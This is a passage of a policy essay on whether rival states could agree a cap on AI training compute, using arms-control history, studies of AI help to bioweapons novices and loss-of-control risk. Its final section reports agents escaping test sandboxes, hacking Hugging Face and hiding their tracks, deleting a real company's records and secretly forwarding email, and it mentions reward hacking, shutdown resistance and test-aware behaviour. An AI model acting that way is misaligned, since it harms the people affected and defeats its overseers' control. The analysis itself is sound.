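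The best evidence against the sceptics is that Washington and Moscow limited their nuclear weapons, the most valuable weapons they had. They did so through the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT), which produced agreements in 1972 and 1979, and a series of later treaties. New START, which took effect in 2011, limited each side to 1,550 deployed long-range warheads.

These treaties were possible because neither side had to give up its ability to destroy the other. Once a state has enough warheads to survive an attack and retaliate, a few hundred more add little, especially if its rival matches them. A shared limit therefore saved both sides money without leaving either defenceless. It also reduced the reward for cheating. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, note that a limit of a hundred warheads needs less monitoring than a limit of zero. Ten hidden warheads could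 decide a war against a rival that has none, but would hardly matter if the rival had a hundred.

The 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty went further and eliminated a whole class of weapons, ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. Both sides again kept substitutes, since longer-range missiles and weapons launched from aircraft and submarines could reach many of the same targets.

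States can sign the same treaty for different reasons. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) distinguishes three reasons for negotiating: disarmament, stability and advantage. It argues that the Nixon administration combined several of them in the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which limited missile defences.

But the treaties did not last. Scharre and Lamberth write that the INF and Anti-Ballistic Missile treaties worked during the Cold War but collapsed once more than two powers mattered. Russia suspended its participation in New START's transparency measures in 2023, according to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control*. The treaty's five-year extension, described in CSBA's *Future of Arms Control In Its Past*, expired in February 2026.

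A compute cap would resemble these treaties, because it would set a number and let each side keep everything below it. Whether states would accept it as easily depends on what they could gain by exceeding it. If a model trained with twice the permitted compute would be only slightly better, a small breach would matter as little as ten extra warheads. If that model might be the first superintelligence, the cap would work like a limit of zero warheads, and one successful breach could be decisive. It is also unclear whether any level of AI capability is "enough" in the way that a secure nuclear arsenal is, since a better model may keep bringing in customers and military advantages however good the last one was.

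### The danger in being inspected

States spent about $2.7 trillion on their armed forces in 2016, and any two rivals could in principle agree to keep the same balance of power while spending less. Coe and Vaynman argue that such agreements are rare because inspectors learn too much. Someone looking for banned missiles at a military base also learns how to attack it. The usual explanation is that states fear secret cheating, but Coe and Vaynman reply that a state can prove its compliance by letting inspectors look wherever they like.

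In their model, one state may arm in secret while another watches. Suppose that

- k is the cost of a secret attempt to build a new weapon.
- r is the chance that the attempt succeeds in a given period, in which case the watcher finds out at once.
- t is the chance that the watcher detects an attempt that has not yet succeeded.
- D is what the weapon is worth to the cheater, compared with being caught.
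- G is what the two states together save by avoiding an arms race or a war, which the watcher can use to reward compliance.

Leaving out a discount for delay, the state complies when

[r + t(1 − r)] × G ≥ r × D − k

The left side is the reward that the cheater can expect to lose, and the right side is its expected gain from cheating. More useful weapons therefore need closer inspection. For example, if r = 0.1, k = 1 and G = 10, the watcher has to detect a third of unfinished attempts when the weapon is worth 50, and 89% of them when it is worth 100.

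Too much openness also rules out an agreement, because the watching state learns enough that it would do better to attack or build up its own forces than to keep the deal. An agreement is possible only if the inspection needed to deter cheating reveals less than that. Coe and Vaynman find that a deal would always be possible, however tempting the weapon, if inspectors learned only whether the state was complying. With perfect monitoring, a rival would respond to a breach as it would have without a treaty, so cheating would bring no extra advantage.

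On this argument, military value alone does not rule out a deal. But this holds only if violations are detected almost immediately. A government that learns six months late that its rival has trained a forbidden model may never catch up in a race to automate AI research.

Iraq is Coe and Vaynman's most striking example. It had suspended its nuclear, biological and chemical weapons programmes by 1996, yet it went on obstructing inspectors. They wanted access to the palaces where Saddam Hussein lived and to the security service that both hid the weapons programmes and protected him. That access could have endangered him, because the CIA had placed agents in earlier inspection teams and the United States was trying to overthrow him. His refusals looked like proof of hidden weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003.

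Between the world wars, the great powers limited the tonnage of their battleships but could not agree on armies or air forces. A battleship took years to build, usually in the open, where spies could see it. Limits on aircraft would have needed inspectors, because civilian factories could switch to making bombers. Britain resisted inspections partly because it did not want France or Germany to learn how low its stocks of war material had run. The naval limits reduced spending on large warships until the mid-1930s, but governments spent on other arms instead. Companies under a cap on training compute might similarly spend more on post-training or on computation when models are used.

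Negotiators have sometimes found ways to limit what inspections expose. In the first round of talks on the INF Treaty, the United States proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere", then realised that it could not accept Soviet inspectors in its most secret factories. In the second round, it proposed continuous monitoring of a single Soviet factory, with a sensor that showed little more than whether a missile leaving it was of the banned type. A compute cap would need a comparable device that showed the size of a training run without exposing the model, the training method or the customers' data. Scharre and Lamberth think that privacy-preserving checks on software might one day make such inspections more acceptable.

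Some negotiations fail for reasons other than inspection. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* argues that both governments must first be willing to strike a deal, and finds that willingness missing. Vaynman's 2026 book, according to New Books Network's *Jane Vaynman, "Enemies in Agreement"*, contends that uncertainty caused by a change of leader or social unrest can open the way to an agreement. So the prospect of a new president may give a rival state a reason to negotiate, even though it also makes that state less likely to trust a signed agreement.

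### Telling a forbidden training run from a permitted one

Almost every technology with military uses has civil ones too. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) argues that two features determine how hard such a technology is to control. The first is distinguishability, which is how easily an outsider can tell its military uses from its civil ones. This depends on what the object looks like, how engineers develop it, where its owners deploy it and how quickly they can convert it. The second is integration, which is how widely armed forces and businesses use it. Inspectors have to look more closely when military and civil uses are hard to tell apart, and a close inspection reveals more secrets when the technology is widely used.

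Vaynman and Volpe examined 24 technologies, some of which changed category over time, giving 29 cases.

| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| Military and civil uses easy to tell apart | Long-range missiles since 1970: agreements with few obstacles | Warships, aircraft, artillery: agreements that rely on intelligence or tightly limited inspections |
| Military and civil uses hard to tell apart | Nuclear material: agreements with intrusive inspections | Cyber weapons, drones, satellites since 1970: almost no agreements |

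They call the bottom right corner the "dead zone". The only agreement they find there is the Biological Weapons Convention, which they consider badly flawed because nobody could verify compliance.

Satellites show how a technology can move into it. Early military and scientific satellites looked different and did different jobs, and the 1967 Outer Space Treaty banned nuclear weapons in orbit but set up no system for inspecting satellites. By the late 1970s, a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also sabotage it. Three rounds of talks on anti-satellite weapons failed, and Soviet negotiators wanted the ban to include the American space shuttle. Even so, Scharre and Lamberth count anti-satellite weapons as a success, because for years neither superpower deployed them in earnest. States can hold back without an agreement, at least while neither side has much to gain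 by going first.

A proposed missile freeze failed in 1964, but the first SALT agreement succeeded in 1972. Coe and Vaynman credit better spy satellites. Vaynman and Volpe point instead to changes in the missiles. They note that American satellites had already identified the main Soviet space-launch sites by 1962, but military and civil rockets then shared boosters and launch pads. By the early 1970s the military ones were in underground silos, where nobody could mistake them for space rockets. If better sensors made SALT possible, researchers might make a compute cap possible by inventing better monitoring. If the missiles themselves had to change, governments may also have to require data centres and training methods that outsiders can tell apart.

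AI appears to belong in the dead zone. Developers use the same chips and much the same training for a medical assistant as for a system that plans air strikes, and they can adapt a model from one use to the other with a little more training or new instructions. Banks, hospitals and armies are all adopting AI. Vaynman and Volpe conclude that efforts to control it face "insurmountable challenges". They repeat this view in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), where they suggest that leading states and companies form an "AI cartel" to enforce standards, such as distinct hardware, that keep military AI recognisable. The cartel would regulate how armed forces adopt AI but would not limit how capable models could become.

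Their pessimism does not fully apply to a compute cap. All 24 technologies they studied are weapons or weapon platforms, and they deliberately left out components such as microprocessors and general technologies such as electricity, so their verdict on AI is an extrapolation. More importantly, they ask whether an outsider can tell military AI from civil AI. A cap on all training runs above a certain size makes that unnecessary because it covers both. During the Cold War, the INF Treaty similarly banned missiles of a certain range whatever warhead they carried, because range was far easier to check. Lamberth and Scharre's *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* lists limits on computing hardware among the ways to verify an agreement.

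Inspectors would instead have to tell large training runs from small ones, and training from ordinary use. Outsiders can probably locate the sites of the largest runs, but they would find it harder to tell whether a known data centre is training one forbidden model, training many permitted ones or answering customers' questions. Inspectors might have to go inside, where there may also be trade secrets and military work. If they could tell these uses apart by measuring only the amount and pattern of computation, a compute cap would be more like the limits on warships and aircraft, which states have managed with intelligence and restricted inspections.

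Under the INF Treaty, this shortcut made each side give up some conventional missiles, while a compute cap would make each side give up every civil benefit of larger models. The cap would also fail if the target capability appeared in training runs no larger than those behind ordinary commercial products. Inspectors would then have to determine what a model could do and what its owner meant to do with it, which they couldn't learn from the size of a data center or its electricity bill.

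## Help for terrorists who want to build weapons

Governments agree more easily about terrorists using AI than about any other danger from it. A cult or a lone attacker could strike any country, and a contagious disease would cross borders wherever it was released. Neither Washington nor Beijing would gain power over the other if terrorists learned to make such a disease. *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* (2026), from GCSP, a security-policy centre in Geneva, finds that almost no government disputes the risk of AI helping people make biological and chemical weapons. Governments do arm militant groups, but usually with rifles and rockets, which cannot spread back to the supplier as a disease could.

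Rival states have passed binding law because of this fear before. In early 2004 the Pakistani scientist A. Q. Khan admitted selling nuclear technology to Libya, Iran and North Korea. That April the UN Security Council, including the United States, Russia and China, unanimously adopted Resolution 1540. It forbids states to support terrorists or other non-state actors who seek nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. States must also make it a crime for such groups to seek these weapons, guard the relevant materials and control their export. A committee collects reports from governments but cannot inspect or punish them, so protection varies from country to country.

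Resolution 1540 does not limit governments' own weapons, which made it easier for the nuclear-armed states on the Security Council to accept. A compute cap would be a bigger concession for them, because it would take a capability away from states as well as terrorists.

### How much help AI gives

AI models outscored specialists on written biology tests before anyone knew whether they could help a beginner with lab work. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, reports that in early 2025 OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties.

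Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) then ran the largest public laboratory trial, described in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with at most two weeks of relevant hands-on experience, and gave them eight weeks in a laboratory. They randomly assigned 76 to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that block dangerous requests. The tasks resembled the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence, but used a virus not known to cause disease. The staff who judged the samples did not know which group had produced them.

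Four people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, against five without it (6.6%). The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. In the cell-growing task, for example, 69% of the AI group succeeded, against 55% of the other group, and they finished about six days sooner. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimate that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

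The trial could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues had expected about 19% of the internet group to finish, but so few did that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success. The trial also left out much of what a terrorist would find hard, such as obtaining materials, equipping a laboratory and joining the steps together.

Mistakes by the models may explain part of the result. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) reread the AI group's transcripts and notebooks for SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and RAND. They looked at a task in which participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA and then assemble them. Hong's team had counted 56 of the 60 people who ordered materials as choosing correctly. But many had ordered several pieces, and the notebooks showed that 27 of the 60 used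 the wrong ones and four more used the wrong method. Of the other 29, 12 (41%) succeeded. If all 60 had chosen correctly and succeeded at the same rate, about 25 would have succeeded, though those who chose well may also have been better at lab work. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes, but nobody has published a comparable laboratory trial with those models.

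AI helped novices much more with tasks done on a computer. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave 57 novices difficult biology problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet, and they beat experts on three of the four problem sets with expert scores. The models alone often did better than the novices using them, so practised users might get more out of them.

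*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) is a newer study of attack planning, mostly by Amazon researchers. They asked non-experts to plan chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks that would cause at least 100 casualties. Some used only a search engine, some used a model from the start, and some wrote a plan without a model and revised it with one a day later. Specialists graded the plans without knowing who had used what. They sometimes rated the AI-assisted instructions as equal to an expert's, but Gupta and colleagues confirmed a material gain only for radiological weapons. These scatter radioactive material, which does not spread from person to person, so a distant rival has less to fear from this result than from the same finding about pathogens.

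Together, these studies suggest that models from 2025 helped novices a lot with knowledge and a little with laboratory work. The finding about laboratory work is probably out of date. A review, *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), reports that current frontier models can accurately guide a user through recovering live poliovirus from commercially bought DNA. Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, argue that the simplest route to biological harm needs only basic laboratory skills, so inexperience is a poor safeguard. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters thought that if a repeat of Hong's trial found a fivefold gain, a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as likely.

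### Known weapons and new ones

Developers distinguish between helping someone make a known weapon and helping someone design a new one. Anthropic has already acted on the first risk. Its 2025 trials of Claude Opus 4 showed notable uplift in acquiring biological weapons, which Zhang and colleagues cite as one reason the company put the model under stricter protections.

Anthropic has a separate threshold for new weapons, called CB-2, and in November 2026 it judged that Claude Mythos 5.2, its most capable released model, had not crossed it. Thezvi's blog post *Fable and Mythos 5.2* quotes the company's account of tests in which teams had 16 hours to work on research problems. One problem involved viruses that infect bacteria, and 13 of the 16 participants who worked on it said they could not have finished in time without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' reports without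 it would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for an earlier model. But no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model overestimated how new its ideas were.

thezvi agrees with Anthropic's decision but wants to know what score would have changed it. That would matter a great deal in a treaty. A company can revise its own threshold, as Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) did for this one in August, but a rival government would want a line that the other side could not move.

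A freeze at the size of today's largest training runs might therefore stop models that help design new weapons, but it would leave every model in these experiments in use. Removing help with known weapons would require a rollback to below the size of the runs that produced the models of mid-2025, and governments can limit that help in less drastic ways.

### Measures closer to the weapon

A biological attack requires knowledge, a pathogen or the DNA to make one, a working laboratory, and a way to produce and release the agent. Governments can intervene at each step. ScholarPeer's *No Single Safeguard Stops AI-Aided Bioweapons, Analysts Argue* (2026) describes a plan with nine layers of defence, so that an attacker who gets past one may fail at the next.

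The first layers control who can use a model and for what. Anthropic sells the model behind Mythos 5.2 in two versions. The public version, Fable 5.2, blocks most biology research tasks and passes those requests to an older model, but life scientists can apply for fuller access through a verification programme (Help Net Security, *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, 2026).

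Such filters also stop honest researchers. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, reports that in August 2026 Anthropic cut the biology blocks on an earlier Fable model by about 85%, while still barring work in virology and toxicology. Fable 5.2 blocks about 40% fewer biology requests than the version before it. The filters still hinder research, but much less than banning the model would.

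The filters also let some dangerous information through. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty getting information with dangerous uses, despite the models' safeguards. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) follows models from ten developers using 542 test requests, some hazardous and some harmless, and the same model can respond differently to the same request on different days. SecureBio did not need to enter a data centre to run these tests. A government could also test a rival's public models by buying access and asking questions, which would expose far fewer secrets than inspecting a training run.

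Refusals are a safeguard only while a model stays on the developer's computers. Anyone who has the weights can run the model without the developer's filters and train away its refusals. Developers therefore have to guard the weights against theft, and governments may have to stop developers from publishing the weights of the most dangerous models.

Companies that make DNA to order can also check each sequence against those of known pathogens and verify who is buying it. This screening works whichever AI model the attacker used, if any. In June 2026 scientists and AI executives signed an open letter calling for tighter controls, according to Enikos' Greek-language summary of *New York Times* coverage. The United States has since imposed new rules on DNA orders, which drew tempered praise from biosecurity experts, according to a *Science* article listed in Homeland Security Newswire's *Our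 Picks*. But attackers can go to the least careful supplier, so the United States and China have a good reason to agree on a common standard.

### What states would keep for themselves

Most of these measures let a government deny a capability to terrorists while its own scientists keep using it, which they may do for vaccines, for detecting attacks or for less defensive purposes. In September 2026, Anthropic said it had blocked scientists whose work could support the development of biological weapons (CBS News, *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons*, 2026). Enikos, citing the *New York Times*, reports that some of the requests appeared to come from state laboratories.

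Digi24's *Inteligența artificială, folosită în experimente cu virusuri periculoase* ("Artificial intelligence, used in experiments with dangerous viruses"), a Romanian summary of reporting by *The Guardian*, describes five cases. In one, researchers planned experiments to introduce mutations that would let a bird flu virus spread more easily among mammals. Legitimate laboratories do similar work to prepare for pandemics, so the purpose cannot be judged from the request alone. Filippa Lentzos, a security specialist at King's College London, told *The Guardian* that AI in such cases amplifies existing expertise.

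Novices with a chatbot threaten both governments, but a skilled state laboratory with the same model may be an asset to one and a threat to the other. ScholarPeer reports the analysts' view that cutting off information and materials may stop a lone attacker, while a state programme mostly has to be deterred. A training cap meant to stop terrorists would also constrain state laboratories, so a government that valued their work would have a reason to oppose it.

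### Treating AI like weapons material

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and technology executive Alexandr Wang build a strategy on the same distinction. They want the great powers to deter each other from seeking dominance through AI while cooperating to keep dangerous AI from terrorists and small pariah states. They call the second part nonproliferation, and it has three elements.

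- Compute security. Governments would license sales of advanced chips, track where the chips go and inspect their buyers. Chips could also report their rough location and shut down if someone smuggled them abroad.
- Information security. Developers would protect model weights from terrorists and disloyal employees. States would agree not to allow the release of models as capable as expert virologists.
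- AI security. Developers would train models to refuse dangerous requests, filter their answers and verify customers who need riskier abilities.

Hendrycks and colleagues think that securing model weights against the most capable intelligence services could take years and would drive away foreign researchers, so they do not ask developers to do it. They think publicly releasing a dangerous model could be far worse than a rival power stealing it, because terrorists are much more likely than a rival power to use it for an attack. On this view, Washington could tolerate Beijing having such a model as long as neither let it become public.

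Their precedent is the help the United States gave Russia in the 1990s to secure nuclear material and chemical weapons after the Soviet Union collapsed. The United States paid to protect a former enemy's stockpile because it did not want any of it to reach a third party. They hope China will guard its AI chips for similar reasons if the United States starts treating its own chips like enriched uranium.

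One argument against a voluntary moratorium on AI development is that armed forces want the abilities that would trigger it. That argument is strong for hacking but weaker for help with pandemic weapons, because most armed forces have little use for them. It also concerns a pause without verification, so it does not settle whether a verified cap could work.

The chip controls are the hardest part for rival states to cooperate on. *Superintelligence Strategy* illustrates smuggling with a facility in Singapore that diverts chips to China, not to a terrorist group. Beijing might reasonably suspect that a system to track chips for everyone's safety would also help Washington enforce its export controls. Chip controls would also do little to stop terrorists from using existing open models, since running a model takes few chips.

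An agreement on model weights and DNA orders would be closer to Resolution 1540, which already covers technology on national control lists that could be used to design or produce the banned weapons. A government that put a dangerous model's weights on its list could argue that it now had a duty to guard them. A new Security Council resolution that named model weights and DNA orders would be simpler, and it would leave every government free to train what it liked.

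### When a cap would add something

People who want a cap can point to three gaps in these measures: users can remove the safeguards from open models, the compute needed for a given ability falls each year, and future models might design agents that no existing defence can stop.

Nobody can recall an open model once its weights are published. Several leading Chinese developers and some American ones publish their weights, so careful filters in one country do little if a company in the other publishes an equally capable model without them. Each government therefore depends on its rival's rules, as it would under a cap on training, but here the rule it needs is a limit on release, which is much easier to monitor. A secret training run may stay secret for months, while a company that publishes weights breaks the rule in public. Open models reach new abilities only some time after the best closed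 ones. Companies use open release to win customers, so the limit would still have a downside, though a smaller one than giving up the models.

The compute needed to reach a given ability falls over time, which weakens the case for a cap on large runs. Suppose an ability first appears in a run of 10^26 FLOP and governments respond by capping runs at 10^25. At the rates of improvement that Barnett collected, a developer could reach the same ability under the cap in seven months to two years. A run of 10^25 FLOP would cost roughly $10 million in chip time at the rate for the largest known runs, so a wealthy group with the necessary skill could afford one. Governments could keep lowering the cap, but they would have to police ever smaller and more ordinary projects. Controls on chips, model release and DNA would delay such a group without requiring everyone else to stop.

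The case for a cap is strongest for AI that could help terrorists create new pathogens. Screening that compares DNA orders with known pathogens may miss a new sequence, and doctors would have no vaccine ready. By Anthropic's own assessment, its released models cannot yet give this help, so a cap could in principle prevent it without rolling back existing models.

But this ability may not need a frontier model. According to Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*, researchers at Stanford University and the Arc Institute used specialised models trained on genetic sequences to design complete viral genomes, 16 of which produced viruses that infected and killed bacteria. A relatively small model trained on good biological data can do such work, so a cap high enough to permit ordinary commercial AI could miss it. Governments could instead restrict access to the most dangerous biological data and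 the release of models trained on it. A general frontier model might still help plan experiments and interpret results, and a cap would limit that help.

Whether a cap on training is worth the lost benefits depends mostly on whether developers can keep model weights from terrorists. If they can, a government can let them train a model that designs new pathogens and give access only to vetted scientists. If the government expects every such model to be stolen or published eventually, the only safe course is never to train one, and a cap on frontier runs becomes a reasonable precaution alongside controls on biological models. Two governments that both expected this could agree to a cap aimed at terrorists. At present, each can more easily believe that its own laboratories are secure and the other's are not, so each demands better security from the other before it considers giving up the models.

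## AI systems that escape control

Guarding a model's weights keeps the model away from terrorists but does not help if the developer cannot control it. In the game between two states, loss of control was the only danger for which each state did better by keeping to a cap, whatever its rival did. That result assumed that both governments put the risk at 10% and that building such a system brings little power. Real governments may reject both assumptions.

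### How people could lose control

Rendall and colleagues describe two ways developers could end up with a system that pursues the wrong goals. First, developers train many models by rewarding good results, and capable models often find unintended ways to earn the reward. Second, developers reward what a model does without knowing why it does it, and many different goals could produce the same good behaviour during training but very different behaviour afterwards.

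An AI system that escapes control could be dangerous without being hostile. Extra resources and protection against shutdown would help it reach almost any goal, so a capable system might seek them and resist correction. Developers may not notice this behavior in time, because leading models can often detect tests and sometimes behave differently during them.

### Why neither state wants the other to fail

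Rendall and colleagues argue that superintelligence differs from ordinary weapons in that no state has an interest in its rival losing control of it. Armies usually welcome defects in an enemy's weapons, such as a missile that explodes in its silo. But an escaped AI system could copy itself across the internet and harm countries other than the one that built it. The builder would also be unable to use a system it could not direct. Each government therefore benefits when the other's laboratories are careful, even if it would prefer that they made less progress.

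Brundage and Werner (2025), in *America First Meets Safety First*, also start from a shared interest in human survival. They add that American and Chinese interests differ on outcomes between the best and worst, especially on which country gains more.

The argument is weaker for small accidents. If a runaway Chinese agent (an AI system that carries out tasks on its own) wiped only Chinese bank records, some people in Washington might not mind. The two countries share an interest in preventing accidents that are large enough, or spread far enough, to hurt both.

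The claim that an uncontrolled system serves nobody may have an exception. Rendall and colleagues quote the writer Lukas Gloor, who imagined an escaped system sending its code to foreign governments with little to lose and promising to help them dominate the world. A government close to defeat might accept. The United States and China have much more to lose, so this speculation gives more reason to worry about desperate third countries than to doubt that the two could agree.

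### Sharing safety methods

In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for permissive action links, locks that prevent the unauthorised detonation of nuclear weapons. Soviet weapons were aimed at America and its allies, but an unauthorised explosion could have started a war that neither government wanted. Rendall and colleagues think governments have the same reason to publish methods for keeping AI under control. When many developers are free to act, the least cautious one can decide how much risk everybody runs. If one country discovered a safety method and shared it, everybody could be safer, because other countries would probably want to use it.

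The early locks were easy to share because the United States could explain them without revealing sensitive information about its weapons (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, 2025). More complex nuclear safety technology was harder to share, according to research by Jeffrey Ding reviewed in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025). It required close technical cooperation and a lot of trust, since each side risked exposing secrets.

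Methods for controlling AI will probably be complex, and some also make models more useful. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers train a model to give the kinds of answers that people rate highly. Bucknall and colleagues cite this as a safety technique that also improves performance, whereas a lock does not make a warhead more powerful. *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a workshop's proceedings, is more hopeful. It treats safety and performance as separate lines of research and notes that companies often publish their safety work on testing models and tracing AI-made content. Safety and performance are probably easier to separate in tools that test models than in methods that train them.

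The United States also had a working lock to share, whereas rivals can share research on controlling the most dangerous AI systems but do not yet have a solution. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, wrote in 2026 that his company did not yet have a plan for making superintelligence pursue the goals people intend, according to Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*.

Bucknall and colleagues examine four areas of research on which rivals could work together. They ask whether cooperation would advance dangerous abilities everywhere, help the rival catch up, expose secrets, or give a partner a chance to do harm.

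| Area | Example | Main risks of working with a rival |
|---|---|---|
| Verification | Confirming how much compute a training run used | Exposing details of chips and security; a hidden flaw that lets one side cheat |
| Protocols | A common definition of an AI incident; standards for protecting weights | Governments bending the standards to suit themselves |
| Infrastructure | A shared computing cluster for safety research | A partner using it to build more capable models, or tampering with it |
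| Evaluations | Tests of a model's hacking ability | Revealing secrets, or techniques that would improve the rival's models |

They consider verification and protocols the easier areas for cooperation. A cap would also depend most on verification, and the United States and China could reduce the risk of hidden flaws by developing the tools in public and paying outsiders to find weaknesses. American AI safety researchers have worked with researchers in China more than with those in any other foreign country since 2017, although most American papers have no foreign co-author.

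Sharing safety methods could weaken a cap. With the numbers used earlier for uncontrollable systems, two states prefer a cap as long as each programme's risk of catastrophe is above about 1.5%, but each is tempted to cheat at risks well above that. If a shared method cut the risk from 10% to 5%, each state would have a reason to break a cap it would otherwise have kept. If both broke it, each would get a payoff of −7.75 instead of −1. Partial progress on safety could therefore leave both states worse off unless they keep inspecting each other. A 29% chance of detecting a breach in time would be enough to remove the temptation to cheat.

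### Trusting one's own controls

Specialists' estimates of the danger differ widely. In a 2023 survey that Rendall and colleagues cite, 40% of AI researchers put the chance of power-seeking AI emerging by 2043 at 50% or more. Hubinger puts the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%. In January 2025, President Trump spoke of AI becoming "the rabbit that gets away", which Brundage and Werner took as a sign that he understood the danger. In September 2026, he told a technology conference that fears of AI taking over were "all a hoax", according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Called AI Safety a 'Hoax'*.

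Two governments could agree that the danger is real while each thinks it comes mainly from the other. Suppose each puts the risk from its own programme at 3% and from its rival's at 20%, with the other values unchanged. Each government then expects −20.4 if both build, so it would much rather have a cap, which is worth −1. But each does better by building, whatever its rival does. If the rival holds back, it expects 3.9 from building and −1 from holding back. If the rival builds, it expects −20.4 from building and −24 from holding back. The two states are therefore in a prisoner's dilemma, even though each is very worried about the other's AI.

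This dilemma is easier to solve than the one over superintelligence. A cheater would gain little, and would lose a lot if its supposedly careless rival started building too. A 20% chance of timely detection would be enough to keep both states honest, compared with about 75% for superintelligence in the earlier example. The two states would still need inspections, but these could be fairly modest.

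A government that trusts its ability to control AI may even conclude that it has a duty to win the race. In 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued that the United States should compete hard because a comfortable lead would let it slow down at the crucial moment and spend the extra time on safety. Rendall and colleagues reply that he assumes China would not go to war to stop the United States, and that Washington would care about safety once it was ahead. The lead would improve safety only if Washington were willing to give some of it up, and they say the Trump administration has shown little concern about whether a superintelligence would pursue the right goals.

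### Lack of control or too much ability

Negotiators could ban either systems that their developers cannot reliably stop or systems with the abilities that would make an escape possible. Nobody wants the first kind, but the second kind can plan over long periods, find ways around obstacles and break into computers, which are abilities that companies and armies will pay for.

In the game, uncontrollable systems bring a small strategic gain, but no government would deliberately order one. A government would approve a large training run in the hope of getting a powerful model that follows orders, and accept some risk of getting one that doesn't. If the controllable model is worth 30 instead of 5, the payoffs are exactly those of automated AI research, and the strongest case for a cap becomes a prisoner's dilemma.

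Hendrycks and colleagues, whom Rendall and colleagues quote, recall the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" and suggest that governments might tolerate a double-digit chance of losing control of AI rather than fall behind.

A compute cap makes agreement harder because training compute roughly tracks a model's ability but doesn't measure how well it can be controlled. A well-controlled model and a badly controlled one could both take 10^27 FLOP to train, and a cap below that level would forbid both. A government that wants to ban uncontrollable AI might therefore still object to losing systems it expects to control. The two governments can agree fairly easily that they don't want AI to escape control, but to set a cap they must also agree on how much ability to give up.

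Rival states can agree on a training cap more easily if both think nobody can yet control models above a certain size. The cap would then allow the useful systems, and the ones it forbids would mostly be a gamble. How far their interests overlap therefore depends on evidence about how well developers control their models now.

### The incidents of 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of experimental models in an environment it intended to be closed. Some of the agents got out and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers store AI models and datasets, to look for the answers to the test. *Who's watching the machines?* (2026), an article in the Chinese state magazine Beijing Review, reports that OpenAI said its models had become "hyperfocused" on solving the test. According to IBTimes UK, investigators later found that nearly 700 agents had taken part and tried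 to cover their tracks. The intrusion lasted from July 11 to 13, and OpenAI did not notice suspicious activity on its own systems until July 19.

Between July and September, Anthropic disclosed four other incidents in which someone had mistakenly connected a test to the internet, Hindustan Times reports. In one, a model reached a real business whose name resembled that of its fictional target, copied user data and deleted records. Tribune Online's *What Happens When Autonomous AI Agents Go Rogue?* lists a similar case from May, when one of Google's Gemini models entered the systems of three companies. In June, an OpenAI research agent got into an Australian government portal for statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance.

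Chinese systems have misbehaved too. Researchers working with Alibaba's ROME agent reported in December 2025 that it had tried to mine cryptocurrency without permission. *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (Thorbecke, 2026) cites a finding by the American company Frontier Security that Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 exploited a gap in its test environment.

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, calls these events a "significant loss of control" and says the Hugging Face agents also took over a large part of OpenAI's own computing infrastructure. The events fit the definition of loss of control that Hindustan Times reports a United Nations scientific panel used in September, which does not require the loss to be permanent. But people had set the agents' goals, often left them a way out by mistake, and eventually stopped them. The incidents are good evidence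 that capable agents will exceed limits their developers took for granted and that developers can be slow to notice, but much weaker evidence that a future system would be impossible to stop.

A smaller incident may reveal more about why AI systems are hard to control, because a safety measure may have caused it. On November 18 OpenAI disclosed that an agent had written scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient, although it never ran them. OpenAI suspected, but was not sure, that training meant to help models resist malicious instructions had caused this.

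The number of incidents is harder to interpret. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British research organisation, counted 11.3 reported loss-of-control incidents a day in the 30 days to August 7, compared with a previous peak of 10.5 in March. The Hugging Face attack happened during those 30 days and probably made people more likely to notice and report incidents.

### What governments concluded

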